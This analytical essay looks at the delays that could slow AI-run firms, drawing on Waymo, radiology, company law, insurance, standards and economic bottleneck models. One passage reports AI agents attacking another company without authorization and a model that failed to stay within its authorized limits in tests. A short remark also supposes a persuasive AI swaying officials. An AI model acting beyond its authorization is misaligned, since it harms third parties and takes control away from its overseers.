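Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner because they are more common. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, they had 841 (82%) fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. These numbers are large enough that chance can't explain the difference, although Waymo chose the comparison method.

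Once Waymo had enough evidence to expand, it did so quickly. Oh reports in *Waymos now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every seven months. The company aimed for a million a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In November it still said only that the number was over half a million. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, thinks the true figure had grown, because the fleet was driving about 6 million miles a week, 50% more than in the spring. At that rate, the 300 million miles would take a little under a year.

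Unusual situations remain difficult for driverless cars. Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction sites in the spring of 2026. The company stopped freeway service in May, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed service in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On November 5, three cars entered another construction zone, and a day later one tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo says nobody was hurt in the construction zones.

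So about four months passed between the restart and clear public evidence that Waymo hadn't solved the problem. A better learner might have corrected the fault after the first incident. Engineers could have tested the correction in thousands of simulated construction zones, but that would have helped only if the zones were realistic.

Some surprises affect a whole fleet at once. In December 2025, a fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across a third of the city. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes how Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, as their designers intended, but sometimes asked a remote team for confirmation first. The requests came faster than the team could answer them, and cars stood still at intersections. Advanced AI could have answered them all at once,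 so human capacity caused part of this failure. But someone would first have had to foresee that a blackout could set off so many requests.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls this kind of progress a "march of nines". *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, by strangecosmos, quotes him as saying that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. Getting from 99% to 99.9% is therefore as hard as getting from 90% to 99%, even though a passenger notices the improvement less. Karpathy recalls a perfect ride in a Waymo car in about 2014. If he is right about the nines, that ride showed very little about how much work was left.

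In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that systems in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into steering can't meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. He adds that AI can't interpret what its sensors don't detect, and that cars detect their surroundings far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them missing. Waymo benefits if regulators agree, because its newer rivals have much less driving experience. But his point about sensors doesn't depend on how good AI becomes, and it means that new driving software can't simply take over most of the cars already on the road.

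Robotaxis are still rare. The International Energy Agency estimates that there are about 8,000 worldwide, according to Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*, a Greek news report. The total is probably higher now. FutureSearch counts 4,488 Waymo vehicles from recall filings, and Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, reports 2,768 for Pony.ai and over 1,800 for WeRide, for a total of more than 9,000. Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* reports a Goldman Sachs forecast of about a million robotaxis in 2030, up from 7,000 in 2025. To meet that forecast, the fleet would have to double about every eight months, close to the pace of American fighter production during the war.

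Salter's rule suggests that taxis would be replaced before private cars. Most of the running cost of a taxi is the driver's pay, so a cheap enough robotaxi could make it worth retiring a nearly new taxi. People who drive their own cars don't pay a driver, so many of them might wait until the car wore out. By then, there might be several more years of evidence about the software.

### Software and procedures

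Many new technologies avoid most of these delays. A firm that adopts a better way to schedule deliveries has no machine to scrap and no factory to build. It can test the method overnight on last year's orders and install it in 500 warehouses the next morning. The same is true of a better accounting procedure or a new way of assigning night shifts. An AI-run firm could adopt such methods almost as fast as it could evaluate them, if it had enough computing power.

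If software controls something dangerous, its developers still have to show that it works in actual use, as Waymo does. Testing against old records also has limits. Last year's orders can show that a new delivery schedule would have saved fuel, but not whether customers would have put up with deliveries at nine in the evening.

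## Customers, laws and public bodies

Customers can refuse what an AI-run firm offers. Insurers decide whether to cover the firm's mistakes, other companies decide whether to change a system they share with it, and legislators decide whether it may operate at all. The firm has to wait for these people, however capable its managers are.

### When customers accept AI

Most of the evidence on customers comes from medicine, where patients tend to welcome AI as an aid to their doctor but reject it as a replacement. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (Maclean, Aniq and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 162 people who came to a London hospital network for scans between September 2023 and January 2024. It found that 78% thought AI would be useful in healthcare, but 71% wanted doctors to be responsible for decisions involving it, and 70% did not think it could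 replace doctors. The review *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* cites a study in which 76% of patients would not be comfortable with a diagnosis from AI alone.

Doubts about accuracy explain only part of this. The London patients were almost evenly split on whether AI would make more or fewer errors than doctors, but 93% thought it important that a hospital treat them as a person and not a number. A more accurate system could win over patients who worry about errors but might do nothing for those who want a person to talk to.

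People may be more willing to accept AI in law. *Objection Overruled!*, a 2025 paper by Eike Schneiders and colleagues, reports experiments with 288 people. Participants who didn't know the source of the legal advice were more willing to act on a chatbot's advice than on a lawyer's. Those who knew the source were about equally willing to act on either. However, none of the participants had a real case at stake.

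The payments company Klarna claimed in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive told Bloomberg that Klarna was hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. He also admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, so some customers may have objected to poor answers rather than to AI.

AI is probably harder to introduce into care for old or sick people. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites research in which people resisted algorithms more strongly for subjective tasks that seemed to need human insight. If that holds for care, a care agency's clients might accept visits planned by AI long before they accept visits from a robot.

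People seem less likely to refuse AI as they become more familiar with it, although the evidence is indirect. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 80% of patients who called themselves AI experts had a positive attitude to facilities that used AI in diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who said they knew nothing about AI. Learning about AI may have made the experts more positive, but people who like AI are also more likely to learn about it. Maclean and colleagues found that their London patients were more confident in AI than Dutch patients had been in a 2019 study, though both groups still wanted contact with a person.

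Attitudes also differ between countries. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* reports that most women in the study wanted radiologists to read their mammograms without help from AI. In a Norwegian study, women preferred one radiologist working with AI, and in a British study, they neither approved nor rejected replacing human readers entirely. An AI-run clinic could therefore open first in countries where people object least.

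None of these surveys shows what patients would do if AI were much cheaper or faster. About 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). Patients might answer differently if they could have an AI report today or a radiologist's report next month. Some people already make such choices. The AI Futures Project quotes a popular Reddit post that calls ChatGPT "a shockingly good doctor", and Waymo's passengers pay for driverless rides. But a passenger knows by the end of the trip whether the car got there, while a patient may not learn for years that a reading missed a tumour. Low prices will probably overcome refusal sooner where customers can judge the result themselves.

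### Radiology

Reading scans looks like an ideal job for AI, because the images are digital and much of the work is finding patterns in them. In 2017, a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since approved hundreds of products, and *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) counts 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology.

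Hospitals nevertheless want more radiologists than they can find. The number working in the United States has grown by about 10% in the decade since Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. Of the 7,469 radiology jobs on offer in May 2026, 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days.

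Part of the explanation is technical. Most approved models detect one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on images from another hospital, and that one model flags surgical staples as bleeding.

Newer models examine the whole image and draft a report. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two that had won faster access to the FDA by June 2026, although the agency had not authorized any tool of this kind for sale. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, a November study run by the company behind one of them, claims that across 50 conditions the company's models added about 40% on average to the confirmed findings in radiologists' original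 reports. A radiologist still has to check and sign each report. But if independent researchers confirm the result, technical limits will quickly come to explain less of the slow adoption.

A more modest plan would let AI report only normal chest X-rays. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software caught over 99% of abnormal images but recognized only 28 to 67% of normal ones as normal. If a hospital took 1,000 chest X-rays and half were normal, the software would clear between 140 and 335 of the normal ones and wrongly clear up to five abnormal ones. Radiologists would still have to read at least 660, though the reduced workload would help a department with a backlog.

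The law is a separate obstacle. The FDA requires the maker of an assistive tool to show only that the tool performs as well as those already on the market. The maker of a tool that works without a doctor must also show that it will refuse scans it can't read reliably. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading. In the UK a human must sign the report, so autonomous reporting is illegal even for a normal chest X-ray. Better AI could pass the FDA's test, but the American payment rule and the UK signature rule require a human however accurate the software is.

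Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes regulation is now the main barrier. He said in March 2026 that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" at once if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Another hospital chief, David Lubarsky, told the same audience that for women at ordinary risk, a negative mammogram reading from his software was wrong only about three times in 10,000. That rate is less impressive than it sounds because few women screened have cancer. If 50 in 10,000 had it, calling every woman healthy would be wrong only 50 times, and three errors would mean missing about one cancer in 17. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied to Katz that AI-only readings would immediately cause harm and deaths. Both men have a financial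 interest in the question, since Katz's hospitals would save on salaries and Suhail earns his living as a radiologist.

Habit is harder to isolate as a cause. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. Some of the others may have avoided it out of habit, but Palmer reports that many tools failed because they raised so many alerts that radiologists lost time checking them, and refusing such a tool is good judgement.

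Doctors have also adopted software too readily. The FDA approved a system for marking suspicious spots on mammograms in 1998, and in 2001 Medicare began to pay radiologists extra for using it, eventually $7 a mammogram. By 2010 radiologists were using such software on about 74% of American mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted it did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. Its payments had sped up adoption, and patients would have been better off if Medicare had waited.

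In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, teaching and advising other doctors. If AI did all the interpretation and the other work took as long as before, each radiologist could handle at most 56% more patients. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and at that rate demand would absorb the whole gain in about 14 years. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images, so AI could replace more of their work. Advanced AI could also advise other doctors and plan scans. The division of time in the 2012 study therefore explains why software that only reads images has not replaced radiologists, but it is a poor guide to what advanced AI would do.

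### Who may own, direct and sign for a firm

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. An AI that manages the company is not a legal person, so the law still requires human beings behind the company. Signing contracts is the smallest problem, because most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can conclude a contract that binds the company even if no person has looked at it.

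Directing the company is more difficult. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires every director of a corporation to be human. An AI-run firm with human owners could meet this requirement in a day by appointing someone who always follows the AI's advice. But that person would have a legal duty to monitor the business, and a careful director would want to read the larger proposals before approving them. The delay would depend on how much the director read.

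The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way for software to run a company without people in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A limited liability company (LLC) is a business whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves. In his scheme, a person founds an LLC, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a particular piece of software decides, and then resigns as its only member. The company would keep its property and legal rights, and the software would control it. Under a model law that many states have followed, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern argues that the founder's agreement can override this. Critics doubt that a court would agree, since the legislators who wrote these laws probably weren't thinking of companies without members.

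Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 moved in the opposite direction, passing laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws don't clearly prevent Bayern's scheme, because the LLC would be the legal person and the software would only instruct it. Ohio legislators introduced a bill in 2025 that would go further and bar AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Such a law would forbid AI-run firms, though a firm might be able to comply by having a human manager approve whatever the AI proposed.

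### Liability and insurance

Customers and courts want someone to be responsible, partly so that an injured customer has someone to claim compensation from, and partly because a person who can lose money or a licence has a reason to be careful. A company with enough money can pay compensation even if no human runs it. Most new firms don't have enough, so in practice they need an insurer.

Insurers are reluctant to cover AI that works alone. Mousa reports that American malpractice policies now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and that the insurer Berkley has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Misdiagnosis already accounts for about a third of malpractice payouts. Insurers fear that faulty software could harm many patients at once, which would make the risk much harder to pool.

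Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 doctors, and each has a 1% chance in any year of making a mistake that costs $1 million. The insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and more than 20 less than once every 500 years. Now suppose copies of one AI system do the same work, with a 1% chance each year that a hidden fault leads to 1,000 claims. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $1 billion in a bad one. With $20 million in reserve, it can safely cover the doctors, but a fault in the AI could bankrupt it.

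An AI-run firm could reduce this risk by using several systems with different faults, or by limiting how many patients one system sees before people check the results. Both measures give up some of the speed and uniformity that copying provides. Many copies could build a claims record in months instead of decades, but a long run of good months would be weak evidence that they didn't share a rare fault.

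The developer can also take on the risk. Digital Diagnostics, which sells an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, promises to compensate clinics for the software's mistakes if they use it exactly as the FDA has approved. The approval covers only adults without an earlier diagnosis and requires sharp photographs of the eye. The promise removed one obstacle without changing the law, but the company could afford it because the task was narrow.

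Where nobody has made such a promise, the parties have to wait for courts or legislators. Nash and colleagues note that the UK has no established rules on who is liable for the errors of autonomous AI. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital. Nash and colleagues expect future court cases to help settle this. Until then, removing the radiologist would shift the risk to patients, according to *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion article in AuntMinnie.

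### Standards and shared systems

Some technologies are useful only if many organizations adopt them together. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of failing to modernize it have become obvious.

An airline can buy a more efficient plane on its own, but it can't introduce a new way for planes to report their positions on its own, because other aircraft and air traffic controllers have to be able to use it too. Suppose the equipment costs $10,000 a plane and would save each owner $20,000, but only once 90% of planes carry it. Every owner would gain if they all installed it, but the first to do so would spend $10,000 and save nothing until enough others followed. An AI-run airline would work this out quickly, but it would still wait, as a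 human-run airline does.

The usual solution is an order with a deadline. In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, ordered most aircraft in busy airspace to carry equipment that broadcasts their position by 2020. Part of the delay was physical, because workshops had to fit the equipment to a very large number of planes. But owners also needed time to spread the cost, and the agency has to work within the budget Congress votes. It can't stop flights for a month to change systems, so controllers have to run the old and new systems side by side.

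AI could make some common standards unnecessary. If two hospitals keep records in incompatible formats, an AI system could translate between them, and neither hospital would have to change its format. This works for invoices and medical histories, where mistakes can often be corrected later. Translation is much less suitable for two planes on a collision course, because the pilots need to know in advance that both will follow the same rule.

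AI-run airlines might agree on a new standard within a week, but they would still share airspace with private pilots, air forces and foreign carriers, each with their own budgets and reasons to object.

### Delays that people choose

Drug regulators deliberately hold back a drug until they have trial results, and nuclear regulators hold back a reactor until they have reviewed it. Some of the wait is paperwork, which AI could do. The rest gives people time to gather evidence or object, so an AI system that eliminated it would also eliminate the protection it provides.

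FDA review can be a small part of the time it takes to bring medical AI into use. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, gives median waits of 29 days for one kind of application and 170.5 days for another, while a new type of device can take over a year. René Vidal, a professor of engineering and radiology, told Eadicicco that approval could take around eight years, including development and clinical testing. Most of those eight years would remain even if the agency decided every application on the day it arrived. Advanced AI might shorten development a good deal, but clinical testing would still need patients.

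Some deliberate delays protect jobs. After Katz's remarks, the doctors' union at his hospitals called on managers to "value healers over algorithms" (Doctors Council, 2026). The union also argued that patients need a physician's judgement, a claim that also serves its members' interests. An economist might call the delay inefficient if it kept patients waiting only to preserve salaries. The union's members would call it a fair defence of their livelihoods. AI could estimate how much each side would gain or lose, but it could not determine whose interests should come first.

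Other rules protect consent. British data protection law lets people opt out of important decisions that a computer makes entirely on its own. A clinic would therefore have to keep a human route open for patients who wanted one, even if its software never made a mistake. A society that keeps such a rule after weighing the delay it causes has accepted that delay deliberately. The choice may still be unwise, and the people who make it often don't have to wait themselves.

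People may also withdraw permission they have already given. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI described how its AI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, without authorization in July. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that after another incident in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause, which covered tool use by its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests. Capable agents had caused these delays, so greater capability alone would not have shortened them. A firm that ran entirely on one model would have to stop work if the developer withdrew it.

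### Red tape and agreement

The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up public bodies as well. It argues that once AI companies have superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), they can use it to overcome remaining bottlenecks, for example by "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". It also expects AI to help industrial firms with bureaucracy.

Some of this is likely. AI could complete an application without errors, find rules that contradict each other and help an understaffed agency read what it receives. The head of Cognita, which makes one of the report-drafting tools, told Palmer that regular access to the FDA had cut each round of development from months to weeks. His account suggests that part of the usual wait came from a shortage of officials' attention, which AI could relieve, though he has an interest in praising the agency that will judge his product.

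In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that important technologies spread slowly because they require social and economic change, and people struggle over which changes should happen and who should benefit. Drafting rules faster doesn't settle these struggles. AI could write an amendment to the British rules on X-ray reports in an hour, but manufacturers and hospitals would still disagree about who should pay when the software missed a cancer.

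AI might help the two sides find a bargain, such as a compensation fund that both pay into, and it could calculate what each should contribute. That would save time if they had failed to agree because nobody had thought of a fund, but not much if each side was waiting in the hope that the other would end up paying. A sufficiently persuasive AI system might get officials to approve something they would otherwise refuse, but this would override the agreement that the approval procedure was meant to obtain.

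### Whether competition would wear the delays down

Firms that adopt AI within the existing rules can put pressure on those that don't. New "AI-native" radiology practices claim to make their radiologists more efficient, according to WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026). If their doctors could read 30% more scans a day, about the gain Mosaic claims for its own models, these practices could charge less or report sooner, and hospitals would have a reason to send them more work. Older practices would have to copy them or shrink. Competition could end a habit within a few years, because nobody needs permission to change one.

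Competition alone can't extend the use of AI beyond what the law allows. Medicare would still refuse to pay for an AI-only reading, however cheap it became. But competition does give firms a reason to seek a different rule. Katz asked the other hospital chiefs on his panel why they shouldn't all press New York State to let AI read images without a radiologist. The more a rule costs firms, the harder they will lobby to change it, and the doctors' union will lobby against them.

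Countries also compete. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a petition to exempt some radiology software from FDA review before sale. According to the petition, the American process is burdensome compared with Europe's, so manufacturers often sell a more limited version of their products in the United States. European rules already allow the sale of ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays on its own. In November 2026 the Swedish company Sectra was demonstrating autonomous chest X-ray software in the United States but was still only planning to seek FDA clearance for some of its products (Sectra, 2026).

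The British case suggests that this pressure can take a long time to work. The UK has a 30% shortage of radiologists, and a neighbouring market has approved a product that would help. But approval in one market doesn't change the rules on who may use a device in another, and the UK still requires a human signature.

Competition between states is likely to affect company law more than medical licensing or air traffic control. A business can usually register in one American state and trade in the others, and states earn fees from registration. If one state allowed companies without human members, founders could register there, although other states might refuse to recognize those companies. Medical licensing rules are harder to avoid because the rules of the place where the patient lives normally apply. An airline can't choose its air traffic control system, since any flight to Chicago has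 to use the one that controls the airspace there.

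## How much of the total lag would remain

How much time AI saves depends on how long each kind of delay lasts and whether the delays happen one after another or at the same time. For example, an airline's AI managers might understand a new navigation system within a day but still wait ten years for the rule that lets every aircraft use it.

### Adding up the delays

Suppose a technology takes 30 years to reach half of its potential users. People spend 17 of those years learning about it, arguing over it and reorganizing around it. Building and testing equipment takes 8 years, and settling laws and standards takes 5. These figures are invented because the studies of adoption lags don't divide them this way.

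If the three delays follow one another and AI makes the human part 100 times faster, that part shrinks from 17 years to about two months, and the total lag falls from 30 years to about 13. If AI also makes the physical part four times faster, that part shrinks from 8 years to 2, and the total falls to about 7 years, 5 of which are for laws and standards.

The general formula is

speed-up = 1/((1 - s) + s/k)

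Here s is the share of the original lag that AI accelerates, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program if much of it has to run in sequence. In the example, s is 17/30, or 0.57, and k is 100, so the speed-up is about 2.3.

However large k becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 - s). If AI made the human part ten times faster, the total would fall to under 15 years, and making it a million times faster would save less than two years more. The size of s matters much more. A hundredfold acceleration would leave a little over 3 years if human causes took up 27 of the 30 years, but just over 25 if they took up only 5.

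If all three delays start on the same day, the total lag is as long as the longest delay, 17 years. Speeding up the human part then cuts the total to 8 years, because the equipment now takes longest. AI saves 9 years in this case, compared with almost 17 when the delays follow one another.

Real delays partly overlap, and AI might increase the overlap. A firm could plan its factory, training and permit application in the same week, since planning would take so little work. But if it started building before it had the permit, it might have to tear the building down. Physical delays also include some human work. If planning and hiring take up 3 of the 8 years of physical delay in the example, AI can speed those up as well, and the total falls to about 10 years instead of 13 when the delays follow one another.

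### Output when one task lags behind

In a 2019 chapter, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied a similar question about output, modelling AI as the latest step in the long process of machines taking over people's tasks. As Jones and Tonetti explain in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the chapter concludes that bottlenecks may hold growth down, but growth could explode if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

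Jones and Tonetti use a model in which every task is necessary. In simplified form, it is

Y = (x₁^(-r) + x₂^(-r) + ...)^(-1/r)

Y is total output and each x is the output of one task. The larger r is, the less a surplus of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Economists usually express this through the elasticity of substitution, σ, where r = (1 - σ)/σ. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so r is about 2.3. If machines could do unlimited amounts of every task but one, the terms for the automated tasks would fall to zero, and total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

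Calculating the total delay is a special case of this model. Suppose each x is the number of times a step could be completed in a year, so that the step takes 1/x years. If r is 1, the total time is the sum of the times for each step, as when the steps happen one after another. If r is very large, the total time is about as long as the slowest step, as when all the steps happen at the same time.

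Jones and Tonetti calculated what would happen if machines did some tasks without limit and nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2% of American output. Unlimited software would raise total output by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less if σ were 0.3. Unlimited output from half of all paid work, a rough stand-in for everything done at a computer, would raise total output by about 18%.

The 18% estimate doesn't include what the displaced workers might do instead. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, twice as many people would be working on the tasks in short supply. With the same σ, output would rise by nearly 50%. But moving takes time, since an accountant would have to retrain to work as an electrician.

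Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. In the first, machines improve as fast as they have across American private business since 1950, and by 2060 incomes are only 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some necessary tasks always require people. An infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but the result shows how much growth depends on the last few tasks.

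These simulations rest on weak measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks each industry had automated and when, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers may change. Neither simulated future includes AI that can suddenly do nearly all computer work.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses matrix inversion as an example of a human weak link. Computers can do this routine calculation on a table of numbers almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. That is a fair description of earlier computers, but advanced AI could make many of those decisions itself, so the example does little to show which weak links would remain.

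### Whether bottlenecks last

When one task limits output, its price rises, and the higher price attracts workers, investors and inventors. Jones and Tonetti's model includes some of this response, because people can find new ways to do an old task, as farmers did when they went from tilling by hand to using oxen and then tractors. But the model's list of tasks is fixed, while in reality some inventions make a task unnecessary, as digital cameras did with developing film. Such changes are hard to foresee, so assuming that every task that seems necessary today will remain so probably overstates how long bottlenecks will last.

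A redesign has its own adoption lag. Electric motors made the line shaft unnecessary, but factories took decades to remove it. A bottleneck might also be a person's consent, and no better method can replace that while the law requires it.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about future growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its writer expects automation sooner than Jones does. The post gives Jones's fastest case as 13%, but the March 2026 version of Jones's paper gives nearly 10%, so the post's figure must come from another version.

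Patel argued to the economist Tyler Cowen that a farmer in 2000 BC could have listed many bottlenecks that made modern growth seem impossible, and would have been wrong. Cowen answered that he and the farmer would have agreed that modern growth would take a long time. The farmer would have been right about that, since it took more than three thousand years to arrive. The example shows that people can overcome bottlenecks, but not that they do so quickly.

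### Where the extra code went

Software is now the best place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each step of the work. A programmer saves a set of changes as a "commit", then submits finished work in a "pull request" for a colleague to check. When enough work is ready, the team publishes a new version, or "release".

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

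| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain disappeared before it reached the public. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort. At that value, if a stage depended equally on code and on human checking, unlimited code would raise its output by only 26%. This calculation holds people's effort at each stage fixed, but a programmer who no longer writes code can spend that time checking it.

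Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, though only a little in one of the four. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any marketplace, and a larger share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover the good ones. Better AI would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second, since people have limited time for apps.

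*So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found a similar pattern in established software. The 1,500 most downloaded packages for the programming language Python had a median of five or six releases a year from 2018 to 2025, with no clear rise. Neither study covers programs that firms write for their own use, and some of the extra code may have gone into those.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the human bottleneck at one software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their pull requests within a year. The firm paid for unlimited use of AI tools, but still took ten months to reach the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with experience, doubling after about nine months.

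The gains were also much larger in code projects begun since 2022, where AI adoption raised output by 44%. In older projects the estimate was 12%, too small to distinguish from no effect. The newer projects used more modern programming languages, so the age of the code may not be the only reason. But the pattern resembles that of electric motors, which were more useful in a new building than in one already fitted with drive shafts.

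The number of pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The firm largely avoided this bottleneck by having AI do the checking. AI reviewed about 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%, while people reviewed 68%, down from 89%. People commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, and the typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many without comment.

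The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that this measure would miss many kinds of defects and hard-to-maintain code. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

So a human bottleneck lasted a few months and then partly eased, because the firm could change its own rules. A hospital could not do the same if the law required a doctor's signature. Handing over the checking may also shift work elsewhere. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code.

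### Three forecasts

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) starts from what economists call the cost disease. Suppose a household spends $50 a week on goods and $50 on services such as schooling and care. If goods become ten times cheaper and it buys the same things, goods cost $5 and services make up 91% of its spending. Making goods even cheaper could then save the household at most $5 a week. Cowen argues that much of the American economy already consists of inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidizes, and that these will be slow to adopt AI or use it well.

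New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a 2026 keynote in which Cowen expected AI to raise annual growth only from about 2% to about 2.5% because of human bottlenecks. After 20 years, that would make the economy about 10% larger than it would otherwise have been. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes his list of things that might hold AI back, including energy, regulation, data and "human stupidity". Advanced AI could relieve some of these more than others. His argument is strongest for public services, because people can't switch from a slow ministry to a faster one.

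Dario Amodei was far more optimistic about medicine in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. He accepted that experiments take time and that people and laws would impose limits, but thought AI could find ways around many of these constraints. By the formula above, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to accelerate steps that took up at least nine tenths of the original time. To cut the hypothetical 30-year lag to 3 years, AI would have to make the physical and institutional parts more than four times faster and almost eliminate the human part.

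Amodei was mainly forecasting how fast researchers would develop treatments, and he discussed separately whether everyone would get them. When he told Patel in February 2026 that adoption was fast but not infinitely fast, he was talking about firms adopting AI itself. He could be right about both. Laboratories could produce treatments ten times faster than before while hospitals take years to start using them.

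Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the most explicit estimate of a lag in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it will be less than 10.

Alexander starts from the personal computer, which he says took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most. He halves that to about ten years because AI has so far spread faster. The gap could be much shorter because AI can do the work of an IT department, connect itself to a firm's systems and train the staff. He attributes almost all the chance of a gap longer than ten years to regulation. But he notes that regulation delayed even Waymo by only about five years, and he expects success in unregulated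 jobs to help AI get permission in regulated ones.

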